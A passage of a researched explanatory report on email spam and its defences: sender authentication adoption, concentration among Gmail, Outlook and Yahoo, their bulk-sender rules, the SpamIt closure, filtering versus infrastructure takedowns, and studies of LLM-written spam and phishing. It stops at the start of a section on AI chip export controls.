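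If an organisation with similar mail received 10,000 messages, 100 of them phishing, and accepted only those that passed DMARC, it would block about 90 phishing messages but also more than 4,950 legitimate ones. A real receiver would not do this, since DMARC gives it no reason to refuse mail from a domain without a DMARC record. The figures also predate the large mailbox providers' decision to require authentication from bulk senders, so legitimate mail probably passes more often now. Wider adoption would make a failed check stronger evidence of phishing, but it would not stop criminals from authenticating their own domains.

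### Giving a domain a reputation

Authentication helps against ordinary spam mainly by letting receivers judge a domain by its past mail. If anyone can forge bank.example, complaints about messages in its name reveal little about the bank. Once receivers can separate authenticated mail from forgeries, they can base the bank's reputation on its own messages. Hansen writes in *DomainKeys Identified Mail* that the owner of a domain that signs a message with DKIM accepts responsibility for it, and that receivers can hold the owner accountable.

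Receivers could already judge senders by their internet addresses, as blocklists do. But several customers may share one address, and a sender can switch addresses. A domain can keep its reputation when it changes servers. An honest company can therefore change mail services without having to rebuild its reputation, and a spammer can't escape a bad one just by sending from different infected computers.

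He can still buy another domain, and many cost less than a dollar. How much this costs him depends on how many messages he can deliver before receivers turn against the name:

domain cost per message = (price of the domain + cost of building its reputation) ÷ messages delivered before receivers block it

The 2008 Storm campaign would have earned its sender about $16.50 in commission per million accepted messages. At that rate, a spammer who bought a domain for $1 would need about 60,000 accepted messages to recover the cost. If receivers blocked the domain after 5,000, the spammer would earn about eight cents.

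That estimate is rough, and other spam can earn far more. A phisher who empties one bank account can afford to discard many domains. The calculation also assumes that receivers notice the spam quickly. If they trust every new domain until somebody complains, a spammer can use each one briefly and replace it. Receivers can make this harder by limiting mail from unfamiliar domains, so that a spammer has to send mail people want for a while before he can send much spam. These limits also slow down honest newcomers, who have to build a reputation too.

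### How many domains publish the records

SPF has become common, but many domains still lack it. Czybik and colleagues checked 12.8 million domains from lists of popular websites between January and May 2023. They found SPF records at 56.5% of them, and at 60.2% of the top million. According to earlier studies they cite, about 37% of a similar top million had SPF in 2014 and 54.1% in 2022. Less popular domains may be less likely to have it, since a 2020 scan of about 168 million domains found SPF at only 25%. Some domains in these samples never send mail, so the figures do not measure how much email SPF covers.

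Many of the records offered little protection. Czybik and colleagues found errors, undefined content or ineffective rules in 2.9% of the records. More often, the records permitted too many computers to send mail, with 34.7% of the domains allowing more than 100,000 internet addresses. An owner can easily allow that many by including another company's entire list of servers.

Anyone who can send from one of those addresses may be able to pass SPF in the domain's name. Because DMARC accepts a matching SPF result even without a DKIM signature, a loose SPF record can also let a forgery pass DMARC. Herr and Levine report that the group revising DMARC discussed removing SPF from it but could not agree.

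The researchers emailed 111,951 operators about faulty records, but two weeks later only 3.3% of the records were correct. Some operators may have needed more time, but they also have little reason to hurry if their mail is still arriving normally.

A government order produced much faster change. In 2017 the United States ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year, and to move to a `reject` policy. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, and later to more than 99%. Adoption was also growing elsewhere, but the order was probably the main cause of such a steep rise. The figures count agency domains with DMARC records, not the forged messages those records stopped. The government could also set a deadline for its own agencies, but not for most of the world's domain owners.

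## What could a few large mailbox providers do that many small ones could not?

The largest mailbox providers, which receive and store mail for their users, can judge a sender by the reactions of far more recipients than a small provider can. They can also make senders change how they operate, because few businesses can do without reaching Gmail users. In 2024 and 2025 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft used this power to make bulk senders authenticate their mail. Many senders complied, but the rules seem to have blocked some legitimate mail, and some senders could not find out why.

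### How concentrated is email?

To find out who handles a domain's mail, a researcher can look up its MX record, the DNS entry that names the server where its mail should be delivered. That name can be misleading. For example, the record for gsipartners.com named a server at gsipartners.com, but the server was one of Google's machines. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, therefore used scans of mail servers. They looked first at the server's security certificate, then at the name it gives when another computer connects, and used the MX record only if neither identified the provider. This method was right at least 97% of the time in each of six samples of 200 domains that they had labelled by hand. MX records alone were right for only about 40% of the domains in the hardest sample.

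The newest measurement comes from Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, who runs a daily count at a company called Live Direct Marketing. These are the shares of domains whose mail goes to Google or Microsoft:

| Domains | Date | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93,538 popular domains | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| 580,537 random .com domains | June 2021 | 9.4% | 5.8% |
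| 3,496 US government (.gov) domains | June 2021 | 9.6% | 32.1% |
| About 659,000 popular domains | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% |

Among the popular domains that Liu and colleagues studied, Google and Microsoft had both gained share since 2017, when Google had 26.2% and Microsoft 7.9%. The random .com domains relied on them much less. GoDaddy, a web hosting company, had the largest share of that group at 29.0%, probably because many small sites use the mail service that comes with their hosting.

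The lower Google figure for 2026 does not show that Google lost customers, because Liu and colleagues counted only domains that stayed on a list of popular sites for four years, while Berezin uses a different, larger list. He also identifies providers from the names in MX records, so he probably counts some outsourced mail as self-hosted. Both studies found a clear fall in the share of domains that run their own mail server. Berezin puts it at 22.4%, down from 44.6% in 2016, and Liu and colleagues put it at 7.9% in 2021, down from 11.7% in 2017.

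Counts of domains also tend to understate how many mailboxes the two largest companies run, because an MX record shows only the first server to receive a message. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) gives the example of zoom.us, whose MX records point to Proofpoint, a company that filters mail for other organisations. But Google's servers also accept mail for the domain, and its SPF record lists Google, so Google probably runs the mailboxes.

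Domain counts are an even poorer guide to how many people use each provider. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, yet gmail.com is a single domain. In a small survey for TechRadar's *Most people use Gmail but don't know how full their inbox is*, 59% of respondents used Google's email, 19.7% Outlook and 13% Yahoo, though it cannot measure worldwide use. Each provider's share of messages is even harder to establish. Google has said that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, but that figure does not show what fraction of the world's mail Gmail receives.

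The bulk-sender rules get their force mainly from the number of personal users. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says the rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts, not to the organisations that pay Google to run their mail. Microsoft's rules also cover only its consumer addresses. The rules' force therefore doesn't come from the carefully measured shares in the table.

### What a provider learns from more mail

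The more recipients a mailbox provider has, the sooner their spam reports let it tell a bad sender from one who has merely annoyed somebody. Google's rules, for example, use two spam-report rates, 0.1% and 0.3%. If a provider receives 100,000 messages from each of two senders with those rates, it can expect about 100 reports about the first and 300 about the second, which is easily enough to tell them apart.

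A small provider that receives 500 messages from each sender can expect an average of 0.5 complaints about a better sender and 1.5 about a worse one. If recipients complain independently, about 39% of the better senders will draw at least one complaint and about 22% of the worse ones will draw none. The provider could wait for more mail, but by then a spammer may have changed domains.

Google keeps a reputation for each sending domain and IP address, according to its *Email sender guidelines*. It also limits how much each can send in a given time and advises new senders to start small and increase their volume slowly.

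More mail also gives a provider more material for training its filters. Wen reports that a language model Google trained on spam, phishing and malware blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. These are Google's own figures, and they do not cover legitimate mail blocked by mistake.

A small provider can get much of the same information from others. Blocklists combine evidence from many networks, and companies such as Proofpoint and Mimecast filter mail for thousands of domains. Liu and colleagues found that use of these companies was growing among both popular and randomly selected domains. But a better filter does not let a small provider make senders change their practices.

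### The rules for bulk senders

Google announced its rules in October 2023. Kumaran (2023) wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many bulk senders had not secured their systems properly, which let attackers hide among them. From February 2024, Google required everyone writing to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM and keep complaints below 0.3%, and it set further requirements for bulk senders.

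Google counts a domain as a bulk sender if it sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Mail from subdomains counts towards the total, so a company can't avoid the rules by sending half its mail from promotions.example.com. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. These are the main requirements and the penalties that Google lists for failing them:

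| Requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Authenticate mail with both SPF and DKIM | Google delays or rejects the mail, or puts it in the spam folder |
| Use a From address that matches an authenticated domain | The same |
| Use an encrypted connection, valid DNS records and the standard message format | The same |
| Publish a DMARC record, which may have the policy `none` | No help with delivery problems |
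| Keep complaints from exceeding 0.3% | No help with delivery problems |
| Include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing mail and act on requests within 48 hours | No help with delivery problems |

The penalties overlap somewhat, since Google also has an error message for bulk mail it slows down because the sender's domain has no DMARC record. Complaints hurt delivery well before they reach the 0.3% limit, so Google tells senders to stay below 0.1%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, that means fewer than five complaints, while 15 would reach the limit. A sender that exceeds the limit can't get help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

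Google introduced the penalties gradually. The company says it began with temporary errors, started rejecting some offending mail in April 2024, and planned to enforce the DMARC and unsubscribe requirements no earlier than June. In November 2025 it increased both temporary and permanent rejections.

Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time but without a 5,000-message threshold, according to DigiCert's *New policies aim to reduce the amount of unwanted messages*. The email company Mailgun reports that Marcel Becker, a product manager at Yahoo, advised any organisation that regularly sends mass mailings to consider itself a bulk sender.

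Microsoft followed on 2 April 2025, when it announced that domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail or Live addresses would have to comply with SPF, DKIM and DMARC from 5 May (Puneeth, 2025, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*). It originally planned to put failing messages in the junk folder. In late April it decided to reject them instead, partly to avoid confusion over why they had been put there, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Microsoft has not described the penalty consistently. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes the junk folder as the first step and rejection as a later possibility, while its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains to senders why Microsoft has rejected their mail.

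A spammer could try to stay below Google's threshold by splitting messages among many domains. Sending a million messages a day to Gmail this way would take more than 200 domains, or about $200 at a dollar each. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign earned only about $16.50 per million accepted messages. At that rate, the spammer would have to use the same domains for more than 12 days to recover their cost, even if Google accepted every message. The expense would matter less to a phisher.

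### What changed after the rules

Google has published encouraging figures on authentication, but they don't measure spam. Kumaran reported that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, before the bulk-sender rules. For 2024, Google reported a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer, and said that 50% more bulk senders had begun following good security practices. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures from Forbes. Valimail has an interest in the subject too, because it sells authentication services.

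If both 2024 figures cover the same mail, Gmail users received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages instead of about 408 billion. The reduction averages roughly 725 million messages a day over a full year. Even if all of those messages had been spam, they would have equalled only about 5% of the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages Google said it was already blocking each day.

Many of the unauthenticated messages were probably not spam. When a shop turns on DKIM, its newsletter no longer counts as unauthenticated, but recipients get the same mail. A spammer who authenticates his own domain also lowers the unauthenticated total without sending less spam.

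The evidence that the rules changed what domain owners did is better. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains adopt authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Berezin also found a visible jump in DMARC adoption in public DNS data when Google and Yahoo introduced their requirements.

Most owners did only what the rules demanded. In Berezin's July 2026 data, the owners of 46.9% of the 458,467 domains with DMARC records asked receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that failed. That share had fallen slightly over the previous month. The most common record, identical across 58,064 domains, contained only the policy `none` and no address for reports, so the owners would not learn about forgeries.

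Berezin calls such records a formality, and they do little to stop other people from forging the domain. But Google required bulk senders to make their From addresses match an authenticated domain as well as publish a record, and it can check the match on every message, whatever policy the domain's owner has chosen.

### Why senders complied

Before these rules, a company that authenticated its mail did work that largely benefited others, since its messages usually arrived with or without authentication. SPF had still become common by 2023, when Czybik and colleagues found it on 79.3% of the domains with an MX record among the million most popular. But few owners corrected faulty records when the researchers warned them.

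A refusal gives the sender a reason to act, provided that enough of its customers use the provider that refuses:

monthly loss = subscribers × share using the provider × monthly income per subscriber

Suppose a shop sends a newsletter to 200,000 people and earns 10 cents a month from each. If a small provider used by 1% of them refuses the newsletter, the shop loses $200 a month and may not notice. If a large provider used by 40% of them refuses it, the shop loses $8,000 a month. Spending $1,000 on authentication would take five months to pay off with the small provider and about four days with the large one.

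A strict rule is also riskier for a small provider. Its users would miss newsletters that their friends at Gmail still received, and would probably blame the provider. When Gmail refuses a newsletter, the sender is more likely to get the blame, because it can no longer reach a large part of its audience.

Google and Yahoo strengthened their position by acting together and relying on existing open standards. A sender could satisfy both companies with the same work, which also met most of Microsoft's requirements. The mailbox providers could apply their rules to senders in any country who wanted to reach their users, whereas the US government had been able to order only its own agencies to authenticate their mail.

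In a Mailgun survey, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with the rules, though many of those senders may have sent too little mail for the stricter requirements to apply.

### Filtering, or control over access?

Google filters spam as a small provider does, by examining messages and deciding which are spam. Its language model and reputation scores make those decisions more accurate. Google needs no cooperation from the sender to do this, and other providers can buy a similar service.

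Mailbox providers can require senders to authenticate their mail because they control access to their users' mailboxes. The requirement applies to honest and dishonest senders alike, and Google can refuse a message that fails authentication without deciding whether anybody wants it. The refusal is effective because the sender has no other way to reach a Gmail address, whereas a pharmacy that lost its merchant account could look for another bank. The sender can still write to people who use other providers, which may be enough for a spammer who will take any customer but is little use to a business whose existing customers are on Gmail.

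The complaint limit combines filtering with an incentive for senders. Recipients' reports identify unwanted mail, and the threat of poorer delivery gives senders a reason to remove people who do not want it from their lists. Authentication also improves filtering by giving the provider a domain to judge. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of better filters by measuring how much spam reaches inboxes.

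### What the rules cost legitimate senders

Some people lost mail they wanted. In a comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, one user described buying event tickets with an address that had forwarded mail to Outlook.com for more than twenty years. The confirmations arrived, but a message needed to verify the account did not, and the user was sure Outlook.com had rejected it. Forwarding can make legitimate mail fail DMARC. Google does not require forwarded or mailing-list messages to have a matching From address, which should prevent some of these losses.

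In another comment there, a business complained that Microsoft was blocking its mail even though the mail passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Somebody suggested that the authenticated domain might not match the From address. A third commenter wrote that more and more companies were complaining to their mail providers, which could not reach the right people at Microsoft. Nobody has verified these accounts, and they do not show how often such problems occur.

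Microsoft told senders in its error message that they did not meet "the required authentication level", but not which requirement they had failed. Office Watch found no way to test mail against Microsoft's specific requirements. Google names the failed requirement in its error messages, and senders can check whether they comply in its Postmaster Tools. But the tools may omit data for days when a sender's volume is low, to protect users' privacy, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. Google also offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements, which, read literally, excludes small senders.

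Small operators can suffer for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. If several senders share an internet address, one of them can damage its reputation for all, or use up Google's sending quota for that address and stop the others' mail. *Serverless Electronic Mail* (2020) points out that mail servers also tend to treat the changeable addresses of home connections as suspect. Microsoft has acknowledged a problem that could make it temporarily reject mail from certain addresses more often.

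Berezin argues that it is very hard to get mail from a new independent server accepted in volume. He has an interest in easier delivery because his employer does marketing, but the complaint is plausible. However, the bulk-sender rules cannot be the main reason fewer organisations run their own servers, because the decline began years before the rules.

Dependence on a few companies creates other risks. An outage or a mistaken filtering change at Google or Microsoft can affect more than a third of popular domains at once. American law also allows the authorities to demand customers' mail from these companies, even if it is stored abroad. Liu and colleagues found that 65% of the popular Brazilian domains in their sample used one of the two. But organisations that run their own servers have to secure them. Liu and colleagues cite the serious attacks on Microsoft's Exchange Server software in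 2021, but add that a break-in at Microsoft's own Outlook service could have been worse.

*Serverless Electronic Mail* proposes avoiding the large providers by letting people run mail servers on their own devices and connect through Tor, an anonymity network. That would remove a point of control that can work against users' interests, but nobody could then impose a rule like Google's on bulk senders.

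Spammers can also use the large providers' own services, by opening accounts or taking over other people's. Google requires its business customers to follow the sender rules when they write to personal Gmail accounts, and it limits how much they can send. Its published rules do not include a figure for the spam that leaves its servers. Other providers can filter spam from Google message by message, but they can hardly refuse all mail from Google without cutting off their users from billions of people. Google holds other email services responsible for what their clients send and advises them to remove spammers immediately. A small provider could ask the same of Google, but it has no comparable way to enforce it.

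## Did infrastructure action or better filtering bring spam down?

Spam fell from almost nine in ten emails in mid-2010 to fewer than half in 2025. Action against spammers' infrastructure and better filtering probably both helped, but the evidence cannot show how much each contributed. A steep drop began in autumn 2010, after the SpamIt affiliate programme closed. Over the next fourteen months, a registrar, a bank, Microsoft, Visa and several brand owners also acted against the spam trade, while mail companies kept improving their filters.

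### What the long-run figures measure

Spammers may send fewer messages, filters may let fewer into inboxes, or victims may lose less money, and any of these can happen without the others. At the Storm botnet's rate in 2008, a billion attempts to deliver pharmacy spam would have produced about $7,900 in sales. A single email that persuades a company to pay a false invoice can cost that company far more.

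Most long-run figures give spam as a share of the email that a security company handles. *The significant decline of spam* (HITBSecNews, 2010) reports figures from Commtouch, an email security company. *Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting* (Chachra, McCoy and colleagues, 2014) gives a share for 2013. Bisson (2018) and Kaspersky (2026) report figures from the security company Kaspersky.

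| Period | Source | Spam's share of email | Spam messages per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2010 | Commtouch | 88% | 7.3 |
| October to December 2010 | Commtouch | 83% | 4.9 |
| 2013 | Chachra and colleagues | 70% | 2.3 |
| 2017 | Bisson | 56% | 1.3 |
| 2025 | Kaspersky | 44.99% | 0.8 |

The last column is spam's share divided by the share of legitimate mail. A drop of only five points in spam's share, from 88% to 83%, means a third fewer spam messages for each legitimate one. Between 2010 and 2025 the ratio fell by almost 90%. The number of spam messages will have fallen by less if people now send more legitimate email. If legitimate mail had doubled, for example, spam would have fallen by 78%.

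These figures can't be joined into a single series. Each company sees only its own customers' mail, and its figure depends on whether it counts messages before or after a blocklist has screened out the worst senders. Kaspersky's definition of spam also includes scams, phishing and malware.

Estimates of total volume are even harder to combine into one series. Kanich and colleagues cited more than 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. The New York Times, quoted in CircleID's *Global spam levels drop following certain events* (2010), put the figure at 200 billion in October 2010. Yet Symantec counted only about 52 billion a day in March 2011, just before the Rustock takedown. The estimated falls in late 2010 are all far too small to explain that gap, so much of it must come from differences in method. Google's more recent figure of nearly 15 billion unwanted messages blocked a day covers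 only Gmail.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, avoided some of these problems by using one source for ten years. It was a spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used for real mail, and it received 127 billion messages. For each of 260 internet providers in 60 countries, the researchers divided the number of IP addresses sending spam by the number of customers. This rate began to drop sharply in mid-2010, and using their model, they found a statistically significant change late that year. The rate rose briefly in mid-2012 and then fell further.

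This series counts the computers that sent spam, not the messages people received. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reflect the habits of a few unsophisticated gangs. It matched Spamhaus's data until mid-2012, when Spamhaus recorded a brief rise that the trap did not.

Harm to victims has not fallen in the same way. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. Adaptive Security's *AI-powered email scams* cites $3.04 billion in reported losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment.

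Better filtering can distort the count of attacks. APWG recorded 45% fewer spam campaigns in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third, but it also reports that mail systems now stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it.

### The closure of SpamIt

SpamIt closed around 27 September 2010, after announcing that it would stop paying affiliates on 1 October. *Dip in Canadian Pharmacy spam* (Martin, 2010) reports that in its closing notice SpamIt blamed "numerous negative events" over the past year and growing attention to the programme. On 21 September, Moscow police had started investigating Igor Gusev, whom they linked to SpamIt, according to The Daily Edge's *Russia's spam kingpin goes missing and junk falls 20% in a month* (2010). Payment trouble may also have contributed. Krebs on Security (2010) relayed an anti-spam blog's suggestion that SpamIt had lost the ability to process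 MasterCard payments in December 2009.

Estimates of the drop in spam that followed ranged from no more than 5% to about 40%. In early October, the security company M86 saw spam fall by about 40% and McAfee saw it fall by 27%, according to Krebs on Security (2010). Commtouch measured an 18% drop between September and October, and the New York Times reported a drop of about one-fifth. *Spam Down 5 Percent Following Russian Investigation* (Liebowitz, 2010) put the drop at no more than 5%.

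M86 and McAfee also disagreed about which botnet had become less active, with M86 attributing the fall to Rustock and McAfee to Pushdo. After a source close to Rustock's author claimed that M86 was confusing the two, M86 rechecked its data and stood by its answer. Bradley Anstis of M86 thought Rustock's operator had been renting the botnet to SpamIt affiliates, many of whom had not yet joined another programme.

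Commtouch, later renamed Cyren, was sceptical at first because spam had often recovered quickly after earlier shutdowns. It waited a month and found that spam was still down. The daily average it measured in December was about 30% below September's.

By then some botnet operators were earning money in other ways. After Christmas Rustock sent less than 0.5% of the world's spam, although its infected computers were still receiving instructions, according to Krebs on Security (2011). M86 found that the botnet was generating false clicks on online ads, as it had already been doing alongside spam. By 10 January Rustock was sending pharmacy spam again.

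The sudden fall in the number of messages sent after SpamIt closed is fairly good evidence that spammers send less when they lose a programme that pays them. Filters would be unlikely to cause such a sudden fall. But it is not clear evidence that any one intervention worked, since police attention, lost card payments or the owners' own calculations could have led SpamIt to close.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

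Other interventions followed before anyone could see how far spam would recover. eNom suspended pharmacy domains between September 2010 and January 2011. In 2011, DnB Nord closed merchant accounts in February, Microsoft seized Rustock's servers in March, Visa tightened its rules in June, and brand owners began complaining about merchant accounts in November. Any of these actions could explain a lower level of spam in 2012.

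Filtering has no comparable start date, because companies improved it gradually. It may already have been holding spam back. A Cisco researcher quoted in eWeek's *Largest Canadian Pharmacy Spammer Spamit Shuts Down* said spam volumes had been steady for 18 months before Spamit closed. He credited both legal action against botnets and administrators getting better at detecting spam.

Even with perfect records, part of the credit could not be divided between filtering and action by banks, because a spammer's income depends on both delivery and payment. Suppose a spammer earns $100,000 a month. Better filters halve the number of messages delivered, and trouble with banks halves the share of orders whose payment goes through, so his income falls to $25,000. If the filters improved first, they cut his income by $50,000 and the payment trouble cut it by another $25,000. If the payment trouble came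 first, the amounts are reversed.

Spam levels also vary so much that a fall after an intervention may be a coincidence. In April 2011, the share of one Pakistani provider's customers sending spam rose more than 800-fold in a week. After accounting for such swings, Edwards and colleagues found that a few takedowns had a lasting worldwide effect, though spam could rise in some countries even when it fell globally. They suggest that real-time filtering and action on card payments may have contributed to the long decline, but their model does not separate out the effect of either.

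A convincing study would count spam at the same point, before filtering, for several years. It would also need a comparison group. Brand owners closed different programmes' accounts at different times, so researchers could compare spam for a programme that had just lost its account with spam for programmes that still had theirs.

Even then, affiliates who changed programmes could distort the comparison. Suppose affiliates send 10 million messages a week for each of two programmes. One programme loses its merchant account and falls to 4 million, while the other falls to 8 million. The closure appears to have removed 4 million messages a week, the difference between the two declines. But if affiliates moved 2 million of those messages from the first programme to the second, both would otherwise have fallen to 6 million, and the closure did not reduce total spam. A good study would have to follow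 individual affiliates, and preferably their income too.

### The case for acting on infrastructure

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, makes the broadest argument for targeting infrastructure. Buying infected computers, fake accounts and other services from specialists made crime easier to start but left each criminal business dependent on its suppliers. It argues that defenders who only protect users and computers are always reacting to the latest attack, whereas the loss of a scarce supplier can stop a whole business.

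Researchers describe the relationship between criminals and their banks as one of the most fragile in the trade, as the earlier payment studies did. Outside spam, sellers of fake antivirus software frightened people into paying $60 to $80 for a useless program, and some of the largest took in about $130 million between 2008 and 2010. These schemes stopped abruptly in 2011, when banks, police and researchers froze their payments. At about the same time, defenders dismantled a botnet that distributed the software, so the payment freeze may not have been the only cause. Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, then became the main successor. Its operators took Bitcoin and prepaid vouchers, which required no merchant account.

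Resources that were cheap to replace made poorer targets. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them to spammers, but the merchants had new ones on sale within two weeks. When Google restricted the cheap phone numbers that people used to open fake accounts, the price of the accounts rose by 30% to 40%, but the market survived. Botnet operators could also buy replacements for infected computers they had lost, which helps explain why botnets recovered from takedowns.

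Thomas and colleagues call their conclusions about payment and other resources "preliminary" and do not name a best strategy. Several of them had also worked on the earlier payment studies, so their paper is not an independent check on that work. In 2015 they still described spam as a thriving source of criminal profit, despite takedowns and widespread filtering.

### The case for filtering

Filtering protects people from spam whatever the sender's aim, including phishing and extortion that never involve a merchant account. Google claims to stop 99.9% of spam, according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). If a filter improves from blocking 99% of spam to blocking 99.9%, a spammer must send ten times as many messages to reach the same number of inboxes.

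Such a claim depends on which messages the company counts, and easily recognised bulk mail can make up most of the total. Teesside University describes a much harder test, which used 63 phishing emails written by the language model GPT-4. Yahoo let 10% of them through, Gmail 86% and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also marked 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written messages as spam. The test was too small to rank the services, and its messages lacked the volume and sending history that help providers recognise a real campaign.

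Chachra and colleagues examined what blocklisting did to spammers' income. They compared SpamIt's leaked sales records with the dates on which URIBL, a popular blocklist, had listed its domains. Of about 40,000 domains, URIBL listed 88%, most of them within 48 hours. The averages per domain imply roughly these totals:

| Sales through SpamIt domains | Average per domain | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
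| Before URIBL listed the domain | $21 | $0.74 million |
| After URIBL listed the domain | $147 | $5.2 million |
| Domains that URIBL never listed | $1,900 | $9.1 million |

Listed domains earned 87% of their revenue after URIBL identified them. One reason is that many mail services moved spam to a junk folder, where customers could still find it. The web addresses from which buyers arrived showed that about 20% of sales through Hotmail and 40% of those through Yahoo Mail came from junk folders.

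If every listing had made the shop unreachable, SpamIt would have lost about a third of these sales. Each listed domain would still have brought in $21 in sales, which would have earned the spammer $6 to $10 at a commission of 30% to 50%. A new domain cost between 10 cents and $10, so faster listing alone would have hurt spammers who bought expensive domains but not necessarily those who bought cheap ones. The 12% of domains that escaped the list were a bigger problem, because they brought in 62% of the revenue.

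Filtering may have achieved more than these results suggest. The records contain only completed sales, so they cannot show how many more there would have been if every message had reached an inbox. They also concern only one blocklist and a product that many recipients wanted, whereas few people search their junk folders for a phishing email.

### Detection behind every chokepoint

Choosing between infrastructure and filtering is partly a false choice, because investigators had to detect spam before they could cut off the businesses behind it. In an interview with USENIX, an association of computing researchers, Stefan Savage describes an early source of the San Diego group's spam data. It was an old .com domain with no real users, so the group could treat everything that arrived there as spam. Each kind of intervention required its own detective work:

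| Action | What someone had to identify | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Close a merchant account | The bank account behind a shop | Place a test order |
| Seize a command server | The machine that gives a botnet its orders | Run the malware and record what it contacts |
| Suspend a domain | A site selling drugs unlawfully | Follow links in spam and inspect the shop |
| Refuse mail from an address | A computer that sends spam | Collect mail in spam traps |
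| Restrict a bulk sender | A domain whose mail many people dislike | Authenticate the sender and count complaints |

The main difference was that a content filter had to judge every message, while investigators had only a few dozen businesses to identify. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues started with almost 969 million advertised links and ended with 45 programmes and 13 banks. A filter that misjudged one in every hundred of those links would have made nearly 10 million mistakes. Investigators could spend days on each business. They also had to be more careful, since a filter's mistake may lose one email, while a wrongly closed merchant account can stop an honest shop from trading.

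Spammers could hide from this kind of detection too. Some shops telephoned buyers to expose investigators, and some spammers avoided spam traps by writing only to real people. Chachra and colleagues found that feeds from spam traps contained 96% of blocklisted SpamIt domains but only 0.5% of those that had escaped the blocklist, whereas human reports of spam contained 25% of these. An investigator who relied on traps could have missed some of the most profitable advertising.

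### Spam written by language models

Language models let spammers reword their messages easily, which is mainly a problem for filters that judge text. In *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the email security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied spam and malicious email from February 2022 to April 2025. They calibrated their detectors on pre-ChatGPT emails, sent before November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of the spam and about 14% of business email compromise messages. The sample contained only messages that Barracuda had caught, so it may not represent those that got through.

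Spammers seem to have used the models to correct their English and test different versions of a message. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that better wording made spam harder to detect, though attackers had not changed their basic strategies. His co-author Asaf Cidon, however, says in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) that AI-written spam is not a worry as long as it remains text.

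Older filters may struggle more. In one experiment SpamAssassin, a long-established open-source filter, accepted up to 73.7% of spam reworded by a language model, but at most 0.4% of spam reworded by replacing words from a dictionary. Using the language model cost 0.17 cents per message, or $1,700 per million, about 50 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign made in sales per million accepted messages. A pill seller could instead make 1,000 versions for $1.70 and send each to many people, but filters could then look for the repeated text.

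Personalised phishing changes the economics more. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested emails on about 7,700 people. The researchers searched the web for each person's email address and had a model write a message based on the results. These messages drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. A phisher could get the same number of clicks from about a third as many emails, so fewer would reach spam traps or draw complaints.

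*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated messages, the same share as for messages written by human experts. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

In the same paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024, correctly classified 97.25% of 381 emails and marked no legitimate message as phishing, which offers some hope for filtering. But even if all 381 had been legitimate, a test of that size could not rule out a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, a provider handling a million legitimate messages a day would misclassify about 8,000 of them.

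Filters can also use evidence that a language model cannot change by rewording the message. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) created 23,100 variants of real emails to compare detectors that use only the text with detectors that also use the sender, links and attachments. A pill seller still needs a working shop and a merchant account, and a reworded advertisement does not help replace a lost bank. Phishers still need somewhere to send from and usually a site to collect passwords.

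Some spammers now send their messages through a trusted company's mail servers. Securelist's *Spam and phishing reports* describes spammers who set up an organisation on OpenAI's platform and typed a fraudulent link into the field for its name. When they added victims as members, OpenAI's system emailed the victims genuine invitations containing the link. Others used notifications from Google Forms and Google Groups in a similar way. A mailbox provider cannot block mail from these companies without also blocking real notifications, so it has to examine the content. Google and OpenAI could stop much of this spam at its source by restricting what strangers can put in the messages.

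## How concentrated are AI chips and cloud computing, and what has acting on them achieved?

One or a few companies dominate each main stage of making advanced AI chips, and most of them are in the United States or allied countries. Since October 2022 the American government has used this position to keep the best chips from China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The controls made advanced chips scarce in China. But smugglers may have supplied about a third of the country's AI computing power by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries.

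### From lithography machine to rented chip

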